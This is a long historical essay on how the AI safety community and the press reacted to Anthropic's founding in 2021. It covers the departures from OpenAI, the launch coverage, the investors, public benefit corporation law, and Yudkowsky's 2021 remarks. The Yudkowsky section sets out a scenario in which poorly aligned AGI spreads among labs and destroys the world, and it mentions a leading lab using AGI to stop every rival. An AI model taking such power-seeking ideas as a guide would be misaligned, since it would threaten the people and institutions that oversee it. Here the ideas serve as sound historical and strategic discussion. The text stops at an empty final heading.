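# How the AI safety community and the press reacted to Anthropic's founding in 2021

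## The departures from OpenAI and the first reactions, December 2020 to May 2021

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. A group of former employees of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced the company on 28 May 2021, with $124 million from investors and a promise to put safety research first. People who followed the field had known since the end of December 2020 that the group was leaving. The new venture had no public name or plan for those five months, so they mostly discussed OpenAI.

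### OpenAI up to 2020

OpenAI began as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In the founding announcement, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues wrote that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (republished for the Future of Life Institute by Conn, 2015, in *OpenAI Announced*). They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the economically valuable work people do, and wanted everyone to benefit from it.

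OpenAI did not have enough money for its ambitions. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, cut his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI also had to pay market rates for computing time, Fortune (2019) reported, while many rival labs did not because they belonged to companies with large cloud businesses. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. It said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. Under the new structure, which it called "capped-profit", investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The ceiling for the first investors was 100 times their money, a cap that Vice called "extremely modest".

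Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a conference that even this would not last long, and that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). The change of structure upset people. The AI researcher Alex Irpan wrote down his reaction the day after the announcement but mostly kept it to himself because "lots of people were yelling". He published it fifteen months later in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), when he supposed the quarrel had died down.

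The other leading lab was DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind, but in May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it). Soon afterwards it began selling its first commercial product, an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send text to such models and get text back).

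### The people who were watching

AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Alignment is the part of that work that tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2020 the people who did this work, funded it or argued about it formed a fairly small community, and many of them belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. They debated publicly on three linked websites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum.

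Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk by its programme officer for AI that effective altruists published, divides the dangers into two kinds. Misalignment risks concern whether an AI system will reliably do what its makers want. Strategic risks concern how governments, companies and other powerful actors will behave once advanced AI seems near. They include racing, in which developers speed up and take less care because they fear a rival might get ahead. According to *Import AI 230* (Clark, 2021), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, the foundation had granted $132 million for work on AI risk since 2015, including $14 million in 2020. Anthropic's first round of investment would nearly equal that six-year total.

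The community's ongoing dispute with OpenAI was about the difference between safety work and capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. Ben Hoffman had presented the complaint as a kind of fable in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Some good people feared that humanity would build a superintelligent AI before learning how to tell it what humans wanted, so they asked for work on that problem to come before work on more powerful AI. Other good people listened, and one result was OpenAI, which Hoffman believed had increased the danger.

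On 11 August 2020, three months after GPT-3's release, a LessWrong user reopened the question of whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin. Friends interested in AI safety and EA had been asking the user the same thing. The user added the word "unintentionally" later, to take OpenAI's good intentions as given and ask only about consequences. Many people would come to frame the question about Anthropic the same way.

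Respondents were divided. One thought OpenAI was trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and so was probably shortening the time left to solve alignment. The same person credited OpenAI with releasing models cautiously and capping its profits, and was grateful to it for supporting safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who would probably have had less support elsewhere.

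Another respondent, who had once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group, asked whether "increase" meant compared with a world where OpenAI's staff vanished or one where they all found jobs at another lab. On this view, a lab matters mainly through its effect on the people it hires, including the resources it gives them, the problems it assigns them, and the opinions they pick up from colleagues. The respondent believed that OpenAI had a larger share of its technical staff working on risk than DeepMind did, and concluded that people who took safety seriously should consider joining it.

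There was also a defence of scaling, the practice of improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The argument was that if present methods become dangerous just by being made bigger, the danger is already present, and it is better to discover it in small steps. The worst case would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems first and leave the easy step of scaling for last, since the jump to superhuman AI would then be trivial. On this view, being able to see what was coming justified faster progress.

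Nobody settled the question, but much of the case people made for OpenAI rested on who worked there, and some of those people were about to leave.

### The statement of 29 December 2020

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman wished them well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". At a meeting earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that they shared the goal of safe AGI and that everyone in the field had to work together.

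The announcement was cordial and mentioned no disagreement. The phrase about products and research came closest to hinting at one, but the rest of the announcement presented the two as complementary. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, took charge of research, product and partnerships together, with safety as a key part of the job. She argued that OpenAI would gain experience with safe deployment by using its models carefully in everyday products. Altman added that OpenAI's focus on research, and on safety in particular, had never been stronger. Later accounts are more direct. The Decoder, for example, attributed the split to objections to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft's investment, though none of those leaving made that case in public at the time.

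The other departures became public one by one. Clark, who worked on policy, told his newsletter's readers on 4 January that he had left "to work on something new with some colleagues" and wouldn't have much to say about it for a while. LessWrong users pieced together most of the rest from Twitter, LinkedIn and hearsay.

| Who left | When | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | announced 29 December 2020 | OpenAI's statement |
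| Daniela Amodei, his sister, who led safety and policy | December 2020 | LinkedIn profile |
| Jack Clark | by 4 January 2021 | Twitter, then his newsletter |
| Chris Olah | around the turn of the year | Twitter |
| Nicholas Joseph | January 2021 | LinkedIn profile |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | LinkedIn profile |
| Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | no date given | a report by the writer Gwern |
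| Jacob Jackson | no date given | his own account; he had a separate project, same.energy |
| Paul Christiano | early 2021 | his own announcement |

OpenAI lost much of its safety staff and people who had made its strongest model, and several of those who left belonged to both groups. Dario Amodei led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, according to his LinkedIn profile, and then ran research. In its farewell, OpenAI thanked him for helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and for setting the research direction together with Sutskever. Brown was the first-named author of the GPT-3 paper. People have often described the departures as safety staff walking out on a capabilities lab, and The Decoder called Amodei OpenAI's former head of safety. Anyone who held the August 2020 view that a safety-minded lab might do harm by speeding up AI development had reason to wonder what this group would build next,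 but hardly anyone on LessWrong raised the point that winter.

### The LessWrong thread

Daniel Kokotajlo posted the news on LessWrong the same day, under the title *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. His post consisted of a link, Altman's words of farewell and a question about whether anyone knew what the new project was. Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI as a governance researcher, and Fortune (2024) reports his count, as a former employee, of the safety staff who had quit.

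A user called catherio pointed out that a whole group was splitting off, and Neel Nanda added that Clark and Olah were leaving too. Ben Pace asked whether the teams around Christiano, Olah and Jan Leike would move with them. Only adamShimi gave an outright judgement, calling the departures a reason to "update towards OpenAI having more of a negative impact on AI risk". On the forum, to update means to revise an estimate in light of new evidence. He was most uncertain about what would happen to Christiano and his team.

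That uncertainty did not last long. Ofer wrote that Christiano had announced his exit the day before. The exchange must date from 2021, since the OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano has since joined, gives 2017 to 2021 as his years in charge of alignment research at OpenAI. Now adamShimi wondered what alignment research was left there at all, and whether it would have any effect on OpenAI's work towards AGI. ESRogs replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. This was a real answer. MATS's profile *Jan Leike* records that at DeepMind he had prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its output. OpenAI had hired a specialist to run the team. (Leike, too, later left for Anthropic.)

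Nisan later commented that 90% of the people discussed were now working for Anthropic, along with a few other former OpenAI safety staff. Because the comment uses the company's name, it was almost certainly written after the launch and isn't one of the first reactions. The figure is also slightly too high, since two of the twelve departures named in the thread, Christiano and Jackson, had gone to do something else.

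The thread has thirteen comments by nine people, a small sample of the community, and one of those comments came four years later. Only one of the nine said what the departures meant for the world. The commenters were clearly focused on what OpenAI had lost. Nobody wrote there that they hoped the new project would be safer than OpenAI, or feared that it would become a third competitor beside OpenAI and DeepMind. In an essay written years afterwards, Gwern linked the news of the "Anthropic defections" with a line about the elves having left Middle Earth. The line fits the mood of the thread, but nobody outside the group could have used the name "Anthropic" in December 2020.

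### Christiano's account

Christiano, who did not join the new project, gave the fullest explanation of anyone who left OpenAI. On 27 April 2021 he introduced his own nonprofit in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), and three days later he opened a question session on LessWrong. A reader asked why so many people had left at once, and whether those interested in alignment should still apply to OpenAI.

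In *AMA*, Christiano declined to speak for the others. He said he had wanted to do more theoretical work and would probably have left earlier if a colleague's departure had not made him manager of the alignment team. But he said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had left, which made staying less useful. Their departures had also led to "a lot of safety-relevant shakeups", and it felt like a good time to change the management of his own team, though he acknowledged that he might be rationalising.

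On the second question, Christiano was more optimistic than the LessWrong commenters had been. The team still existed under Leike, other groups at OpenAI had started similar work, and OpenAI still seemed to him a good place to go. He cared about such teams because he thought humanity might fail at alignment by doing a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not especially hard. In that case, he thought, people with practice on the most advanced models would be the best protection. He knew OpenAI far better than the commenters in Kokotajlo's thread, but he had left some months earlier, had built the team he was praising, and warned readers that he was less well informed than before.

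The same session includes an argument about speeding up AI that is more relevant to the new venture than anything in the December thread, though neither side applied it to the venture. Another reader asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain how. He answered that it might give "social cover for irresponsible projects that want to pretend they are contributing to alignment", among other possibilities, and that alignment techniques might make AI more useful and so bring dangerous systems sooner. The second possibility did not worry him much. He reasoned that he was a large part of the small effort on alignment, but would be a small part of the huge effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time. A commenter objected that this underestimated the community's influence. If its members were right about where AI was heading while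 most of the field was wrong, a few of them might advance capabilities as much as a far larger number of ordinary researchers could. The researchers behind GPT-3 were a fair example, and several of them had just left OpenAI to work together.

In late May, well-connected observers still did not know what the new project was. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large readership in the AI safety community, mentioned the departures in *Links For May*. The post was out by 21 May, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released an audio version. Alexander wrote that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers, among whom he counted Clark, had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons", and that Dario Amodei was now working with a new nonprofit, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Amodei and his colleagues announced their company, Anthropic, a week later.

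## The launch in the press, May and June 2021

Anthropic introduced itself on Friday 28 May 2021 with a short notice that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually the first large round in which a start-up sells shares to outside investors. It called itself "an AI safety and research company". Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela was president. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on research that needed a great deal of computing power, to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It did not define these terms. In the field, "steerable" generally means that people can direct a system, "interpretable" that researchers can make sense of its inner workings, and "robust" that it keeps behaving properly in situations its training did not cover.

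The research would try to make large models more reliable, produce tools for interpreting them, and make human feedback a larger part of how developers build and release them. Anthropic also presented its team's earlier research in a single list, without separating safety work from capabilities work. The list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about practical ways AI systems might go wrong, and work on learning from human preferences. It also included GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves as developers scale it up.

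Dario Amodei expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", and the announcement did not mention products, customers or revenue. But he also wanted to make the advances needed to "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then to deploy those systems in ways that benefited people. In *Excited to announce what we’ve been working on this year*, a set of tweets from the same day, Daniela Amodei (2021) said that the company was hiring and would have more to share later in the year.

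### Why they had left

OpenAI had presented the departures as friendly in December, but Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that the split followed "differences over the group's direction", which had arisen after OpenAI accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. They cited two people familiar with the split.

That sentence places the disagreement after the Microsoft deal but leaves open what each side wanted. The dispute could have been about selling products, safety, or who got to make the decisions. The timing is also vague. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and Amodei stayed for another seventeen months, during which OpenAI released GPT-3 and began selling access to its models. If the deal led him to leave, it did not do so immediately.

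The founders' announcement did not mention OpenAI by name. They said more in a recorded conversation of March 2022, which Andy Matuschak excerpted in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his public notes. Dario Amodei recalled that the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and eventually decided it would be better to have an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. Daniela Amodei likewise talked about getting the group together to do focused research. Neither mentioned Microsoft in the passages Matuschak chose. They were speaking nine months after the launch and had good reason to be polite about a former employer, but their account does not contradict the Financial Times, since people who want control of an organisation's strategy have often disagreed with the one they were following. It also suggests that the founders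 had no objection to building bigger models, since Dario Amodei counted scaling as a large part of the path to AGI.

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), published on 2 June, was much blunter about OpenAI. It described OpenAI as a nonprofit that had gradually turned into "a revenue generator" and become "something of a Microsoft vassal". Besides taking the billion dollars, OpenAI used a supercomputer on Microsoft's cloud, licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft, and was now raising Microsoft money to invest in other companies. AI Business put all this under the heading "Schism" but did not report why anyone had left. Readers could easily infer that OpenAI's commercial turn was the reason, but the only direct evidence for this in that week's coverage came from the Financial Times's two unnamed sources.

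Reporters also disagreed about how many people had left OpenAI for Anthropic. AI Business counted eleven, naming the two Amodeis and nine others. Only one publicly listed employee, Andrew Jones, had come from elsewhere. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* put the number at around twelve besides the Amodeis, or about fourteen in all. The higher figure is probably closer, because AI Business wrote "at least nine" and left out Chris Olah, whom Matuschak lists among the founders.

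Both outlets identified Dario Amodei as OpenAI's former vice president of research. In a machine-written abstract of the article by Waters and Kruppa, he is the "former head of AI safety". He had held both jobs, the research one more recently. The title mattered because a safety chief leaving with his colleagues sounds like a protest, while a research chief doing so sounds more like the start of a rival firm. People later argued about which description was fair.

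AI Business also looked up the company's paperwork and found that Anthropic had registered in California on 3 February. The company had therefore been on the public record for almost four months while outsiders were still guessing at what Amodei was doing, though they would have needed to know its name to find it.

### Models that nobody understood

The Financial Times headline was about a rebellion, while Devin Coldewey's (2021) TechCrunch article, *Anthropic is the new AI research outfit from OpenAI's Dario Amodei*, began with the technology. Coldewey wrote that AI had grown from "a menagerie of research projects" to include a few "titanic, industry-powering models like GPT-3", then turned to what the sector needed as a result. Several of Anthropic's staff had helped build GPT-3, so the company was partly a response to the success of their own work.

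Vox covered the launch on the same day. Kelsey Piper (2021), in *Future perfect newsletter*, focused on how little anyone understood about the inside of AI systems. According to a machine-written abstract, she worried that this could cause trouble once people used AI, which had become good at tasks such as generating images and playing video games, for medical research or for steering policy. Anthropic would begin, in her words, by "building tools that [external] researchers can use to understand their programs". The company thought this kind of work would do the most good because it expected other AI researchers to take it up more widely than the alternatives.

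This plan is clear and fairly modest. A lab that gives other researchers useful tools can make its competitors' systems safer without selling anything or having the best model. It would still need large models of its own, if only to study them, which may explain part of the spending on computing power but not why Amodei also wanted those models to be "more capable" and more general. Someone who read only Piper could have thought Anthropic was a kind of toolmaker for other researchers, while the company's own announcement described a developer of AI systems.

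Tech Brew drew attention to the way the two companies described themselves. OpenAI was a "research and deployment" company and Anthropic a "safety and research" company. The contrast was neat, and Tech Brew immediately complicated it by pointing out that OpenAI was working on safety as well, by adding human reviewers and building a system to monitor how customers used its models. (Amodei's plan to deploy Anthropic's systems eventually would have complicated it further.)

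The newsletter also said that, "despite the fanfare", there were few details of how Anthropic meant to reach its goal, and warned that explaining the behaviour of AI systems had been difficult since the field began. Tech Brew closed with a remark by Daniela Amodei that the team would be "focused on pushing forward our research for the next few months".

The danger Tech Brew described was bias. Language models absorb prejudices from the internet text they learn from, and their complexity makes those prejudices hard to find, let alone trace to a source. Bias was a real problem in 2021 that most readers would recognise, but the article does not mention human extinction, the fear that had brought much of the AI safety community together.

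Matt Clifford did make that connection in *TiB 167*, an issue of his weekly newsletter *Thoughts in Between*. Clifford helped run Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups, and wrote for entrepreneurs, investors and politicians. He introduced his readers to AI safety and existential risk, and pointed out the effective altruists among Anthropic's investors.

Clifford thought that Anthropic would be "an important test for the whole approach" of what he called "safety through explainability". Recent breakthroughs such as GPT-3 had come from scaling models far past the point where humans could follow what they were doing. Anthropic's founders had played a key part in this, so they understood the difficulty as well as anyone. Clifford said only that the approach was promising, but his argument also implies that if they failed to make large models understandable, it would be hard to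 blame inexperience. He didn't consider that explainability might succeed and still not be enough, for example if researchers could see that a model was pursuing the wrong goal but did not know how to correct it.

### The investors and the legal form

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment round. Anthropic also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and ended the list with "and others". In May 2026 Semafor repeated a report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been an early investor in Anthropic. His name does not appear in the lists from 2021, and Semafor did not say when he invested, so it is unclear whether he was one of the "others".

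Tech Brew calculated that the round was 6.5 times the size of the average Series A, which implies an average of about $19 million. The Financial Times called it "record cash" in its headline. It cannot have been the most any AI lab had raised, because Microsoft had put roughly eight times as much into OpenAI two years before, but it was a great deal of money for a company with no product. Neither Tech Brew nor AI Business reported what share of Anthropic the investors had received.

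AI Business, unlike most of the coverage, asked what kind of company Anthropic was, which partly determined what the investors could expect in return. Anthropic was a for-profit company, though its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) might suggest something close to a charity. It had first registered in Delaware, where, AI Business explained, a company that wants to call itself a PBC needs only to believe that its work does the public some good. It has to report on this to its stockholders once every two years, but nobody audits or certifies the claim.

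That is roughly right, though Delaware law requires a little more than belief. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, whose relevant provisions have not changed since 2021, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. A company can write stricter terms into its own rules, such as a requirement to publish the statement or have a third party certify it, but it doesn't have to.

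Enforcement is weaker still. Directors legally fulfill their duty to the company and its stockholders in a decision involving the balance if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. In a private company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance.

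If Anthropic's directors had neglected its public benefit in 2021, the general public could not have sued them. The founders and the larger investors were the people most likely to hold enough shares to sue. The investor list therefore mattered, because investors who cared about AI safety could use the PBC form to press the company on it, while those who cared mainly about returns had no obligation to act.

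AI Business then wrongly claimed that if Anthropic had incorporated as a PBC in California, it could not have distributed profits or dividends to anyone. Section 5410 of the California Corporations Code does forbid distributions, but it applies to *nonprofit* public benefit corporations, a different kind of organisation with a similar name. Such a nonprofit has no shareholders, so it could not have sold a Series A.

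The closer match in California is the "benefit corporation", legally defined as a company under the state's ordinary corporation law that has chosen to accept some extra obligations (LegalFix, *Section 14601*). Under *Corporations Code section 14630*, it must report to its shareholders every year rather than every two, assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, and post the report on its website if it has one. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2017) compared the two states' rules and noted that Delaware was the only state with such laws that did not require a third-party standard. It advised companies to consider using one anyway.

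California law would therefore have required Anthropic to disclose more to the public, and more often. It would not have stopped the company from paying its investors or required an audit, since the assessment "does not need to be audited or certified by a third party". The two states' rules differed much less than AI Business suggested. Its main point still holds, because the words "public benefit" in Anthropic's legal name told outsiders very little about how the company would behave.

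### A third competitor

Clifford said it had "almost become conventional wisdom" that start-ups could not usefully compete with DeepMind and OpenAI in AGI research. He found it "fascinating" that a new company had similarly large ambitions. He compared Anthropic with DeepMind more directly than anyone else in the launch coverage, and treated the new company as a competitor from the start.

The company's recruitment material also suggested that it planned to build large models itself. AI Business quoted a job listing in which Anthropic described its staff as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and contrasted this with work on "smaller and more specific puzzles". Large models are expensive, so a group that wanted to build them had more reason to concentrate its people and money on a few projects than a safety institute that meant only to analyse other companies'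 systems.

Anyone worried about AI labs racing each other had an obvious reason to be concerned about a third well-funded lab. If DeepMind and OpenAI were already hurrying because of each other, another serious competitor might make both hurry more, whatever its founders intended. One possible reply was that a careful lab near the front might set a better example or develop methods that the others would copy. Neither argument appears in AI Business, Tech Brew or Clifford, or in the abstracts of the Financial Times and Vox pieces. Clifford brought up both competition and existential risk, but in separate paragraphs, and did not ask whether competition might increase the risk.

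This is not very surprising in business and technology reporting. The journalists had a split at a famous lab, an unusually large investment and some well-known investors to write about, and the company had published no research yet. Few people besides LessWrong readers were familiar with the worry about racing in 2021. Still, the journalists had the material to ask the question. AI Business, the most suspicious of the outlets, printed Amodei's full sentence about building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", but its criticism was about Microsoft and dividends.

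## How alignment researchers and effective altruists judged the new lab, June 2021 to early 2022

Few alignment researchers or effective altruists put a judgement of Anthropic in writing, although they had worried about racing for years and a third well-funded lab might make the other two hurry. They mostly responded by investing in the company, applying for jobs there or recommending it to others. The most detailed written judgement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought better of Anthropic's people than of most others in AI but expected this to give the world an extra year or two at best.

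### Investors and recruits

Several of Anthropic's investors were already paying for AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012. In September 2021 he was annotating a long written debate about alignment between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo. Dustin Moskovitz funded the field through Open Philanthropy, and the Swiss-based Center for Emerging Risk Research helped fund the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with how advanced AI might cause enormous suffering.

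No alignment group had ever had this much money. MIRI, which had the largest budget of any organisation working only on alignment, spent about $7.5 million in 2020. Anthropic's first round could have funded MIRI at that rate for sixteen years. But an investment is weaker evidence of approval than a grant, since investors may also want a return or a say in what the company does. Tallinn later explained why he invested.

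Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, also disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy supported many of the people best placed to criticise her company. Their published work does not show whether this made any of them more reluctant to write about it.

Researchers also joined Anthropic, including Neel Nanda, who had helped LessWrong users work out who was leaving OpenAI and was working at Anthropic by December 2021. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, recommended the company in the August 2021 podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He called the company a "very exciting project" and told listeners that they didn't have to be AI researchers to work there.

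Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, made a more direct appeal in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which he posted on LessWrong on 23 November 2021. Any programmer who could write a substantial improvement to a major machine-learning library, he wrote, should expect the main safety labs to want an interview that day. (Jones's list of those labs has changed since. It now includes Apollo Research, which did not exist in 2021, and no longer includes Cohere, which one commenter asked about.)

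Many people wanted such work. Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, had just received 500 applications for a training programme with 30 places. One commenter under Jones's post decided to treat it as the explanation for a rejection Anthropic had sent five minutes earlier. Another was frustrated that the community had spent years telling people AI was an emergency while implying that only elite programmers who could move to the San Francisco Bay Area could help.

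### Why a safety lab would build large models

Olah and Jones both explained why people who feared powerful AI might want to build it. Olah told Wiblin that he had no very confident view of the safety problem, that he had often been wrong about it, and that theorising in advance could easily lead people astray. He preferred to examine real systems to find out how they might be unsafe. 80,000 Hours listed among the episode's topics why Olah thought it "necessary to work with the largest models". In its show notes, it described Anthropic as trying to "co-develop" safety techniques while scaling up large models.

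Olah also hoped to find what he called scaling laws for safety. Ordinary scaling laws form a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. If alignment changed as regularly with size, researchers could measure existing models and estimate the safety of larger ones before anyone built them. He said safety work was "always playing catch-up", and a law like this might let it get ahead. Looking for one would require models of many sizes, including big ones.

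Jones didn't think GPT-3 was an existential threat, but he found it plausible that it already had some of the problems of dangerous future systems, and that solving them in GPT-3 would help later. Safety researchers who could previously only predict what might go wrong could now run experiments. These experiments needed software projects with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had the skills to manage them.

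His argument depends on present models failing in ways that resemble the failures of much stronger ones, and he claimed only that this was plausible. It also doesn't show that a safety group must train its own frontier models. By the end of 2021 anyone could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. But outsiders could not see its parameters, which Olah's research requires, so the case for Anthropic was stronger for interpretability than for behavioral experiments.

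Another reason to want such a lab was that, if somebody was going to build AGI, it might help to have careful people among the leaders. One of the most pessimistic people in the field came closest to stating this argument outright.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky, who had founded MIRI in 2000, answered questions in early September 2021 in an online chat where nearly all the other participants were anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He added a preface after a colleague, Andrew Critch, reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try. Yudkowsky wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic "would rather coordinate than destroy the world", but he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had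 spread beyond them.

Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first. He thought another group would have it about a year later, unless China, France or somebody else immediately stole the code and ran it at greater strength. If that group was Anthropic, he could "maybe see them also not amping up their AGI". Two years after that, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He did not see how the world could survive past that point.

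Yudkowsky thought Anthropic's restraint would make little difference because of how he expected AGI to work. He imagined a system that its owners could strengthen simply by adding computing power, but that would for a long time be too poorly aligned for anyone to do this safely. A careful lab would limit the computing power, but every other group with the code would face the same choice. Even if the first three held back, he expected the fourth to add more.

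The risk grows quickly with the number of groups. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but if, for illustration, each group had a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would hold back is 73% with three groups and 35% with ten. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than this, because he expected the later groups to be less careful than the first.

The leading lab could escape the problem by using its AGI to stop everyone else from building one, but Yudkowsky believed that a system powerful enough to do that would be too hard to align in the two years or so before others caught up. He therefore called the difficulty technical. He thought cooperation among a handful of labs, or even governments, could delay catastrophe but not prevent it. He still wanted them to cooperate, because an extra year was worth having and something unexpected might turn up. He advised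 anyone who preferred not to destroy the world to consider joining forces with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, or with whoever else was in the lead and felt the same way, and not to be "too picky" about it.

One effective altruist doubted that the later groups would be so deadly. Russia, they argued, has thousands of geniuses and many weapons but probably couldn't conquer the world, so a superhuman AGI run by France or Facebook probably couldn't either, unless it was superhuman by a very wide margin. They added that other countries would try to intervene once they saw one system pulling ahead. Another reader replied that the Spanish conquistadors had succeeded despite fighting one another, because they got far larger numbers of local warriors to fight for them. If the doubter was right, the time gained by a careful lab would be much more useful than Yudkowsky supposed, because humanity might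 survive to use it.

### Secrecy and "stack more layers"

Yudkowsky regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource, and he complained that researchers were using it up by publishing. A group can keep a result to itself, announce it, explain in a paper how to reproduce it, release the code, or release the trained model. Each step helps competitors more than the last and brings the researcher more prestige. He wanted labs to let people keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion, and to tell only colleagues who needed to know, because he thought anything 150 employees knew would leak in casual conversation.

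Yudkowsky was talking about the whole field, and DeepMind in particular, but his reasoning also applied to Anthropic, which had told Vox that it planned to build tools for outside researchers. Even a lab with excellent motives could help its rivals catch up if its publications made large models easier to build. A LessWrong commenter found the emphasis on secrecy confusing, because alignment needed as many people working on it as possible and AI developers could use only what they knew about. The commenter thought secrecy made sense only for a group that meant to solve both alignment and capabilities by itself. The two positions are compatible if a lab can publish its safety research without revealing how to build stronger models, but that is difficult when the same experiments produce both kinds of knowledge.

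One participant in the chat asked how Anthropic fell short of the "closed" and "trustworthy" projects that Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky answered that it seemed to be "a package deal". He wanted to try some ideas with a few people he trusted, without publishing the results. If Anthropic had let him work with five particular employees, separately from everyone else, he would have seen that as a possible step forward. He wasn't sure that the company had time for him, or any interest in AI work other than "stack more layers" and closely related approaches. Neural networks process information in successive layers, and the phrase is a joke about researchers who improve them mostly by making them bigger.

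The joke reflected a real disagreement about where AGI would come from. Yudkowsky expected AGI to look more like MuZero than GPT-3. MuZero was a DeepMind program that learned to play games and could plan further ahead when it had more computing power. He said that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", which puzzled a reader who had thought of it as the standard example of a system that did. Another commenter said Yudkowsky probably meant scaling with the computing power used to run a system, rather than to train it, but still disagreed with him about GPT-3. If Yudkowsky was right, Anthropic's founders had become experts in the wrong kind of model for the problem that worried him most.

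Yudkowsky was critical of Olah's work but rated it above most of the field. He predicted that Olah would "get far too little done far too late". When a dangerous system arrived, researchers would have an interesting picture of some pattern in its 47th layer, but they would need to know whether it was plotting to kill them. Still, he thought Olah was at least trying to do something that might lead somewhere important, which he considered exceptional in a field full of work that was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said more money would not obviously help, because it would pay for more poor research.

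Olah had acknowledged the same gap a few weeks earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit (a connected piece of a network) anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing the gap, partly because recurring patterns might simplify the task and partly because people might put a lot of work into it if the stakes were high enough. He also had more modest goals in case he failed. Researchers might learn to tell whether a model was being manipulative without understanding the rest of it, or might catch only some dangerous systems before anyone used them. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against these goals, though catching only some dangerous systems would hardly reassure someone who thought the first failure would kill everyone.

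Yudkowsky also compared the labs as places where he might work. He said he would be "super interested" in working with DeepMind's researchers if the company gave them a protected space for secret projects. He had reservations about Anthropic's package deal. He was more worried about "OpenAI-minus-Anthropic", because he thought openness about AGI was close to the worst possible strategy and many of the people who understood this had left. He said he would reconsider if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission. He therefore ranked OpenAI last of the three, but he was judging how each lab handled secrets and whether he could work there, not its overall safety.

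### The quarrel under the transcript

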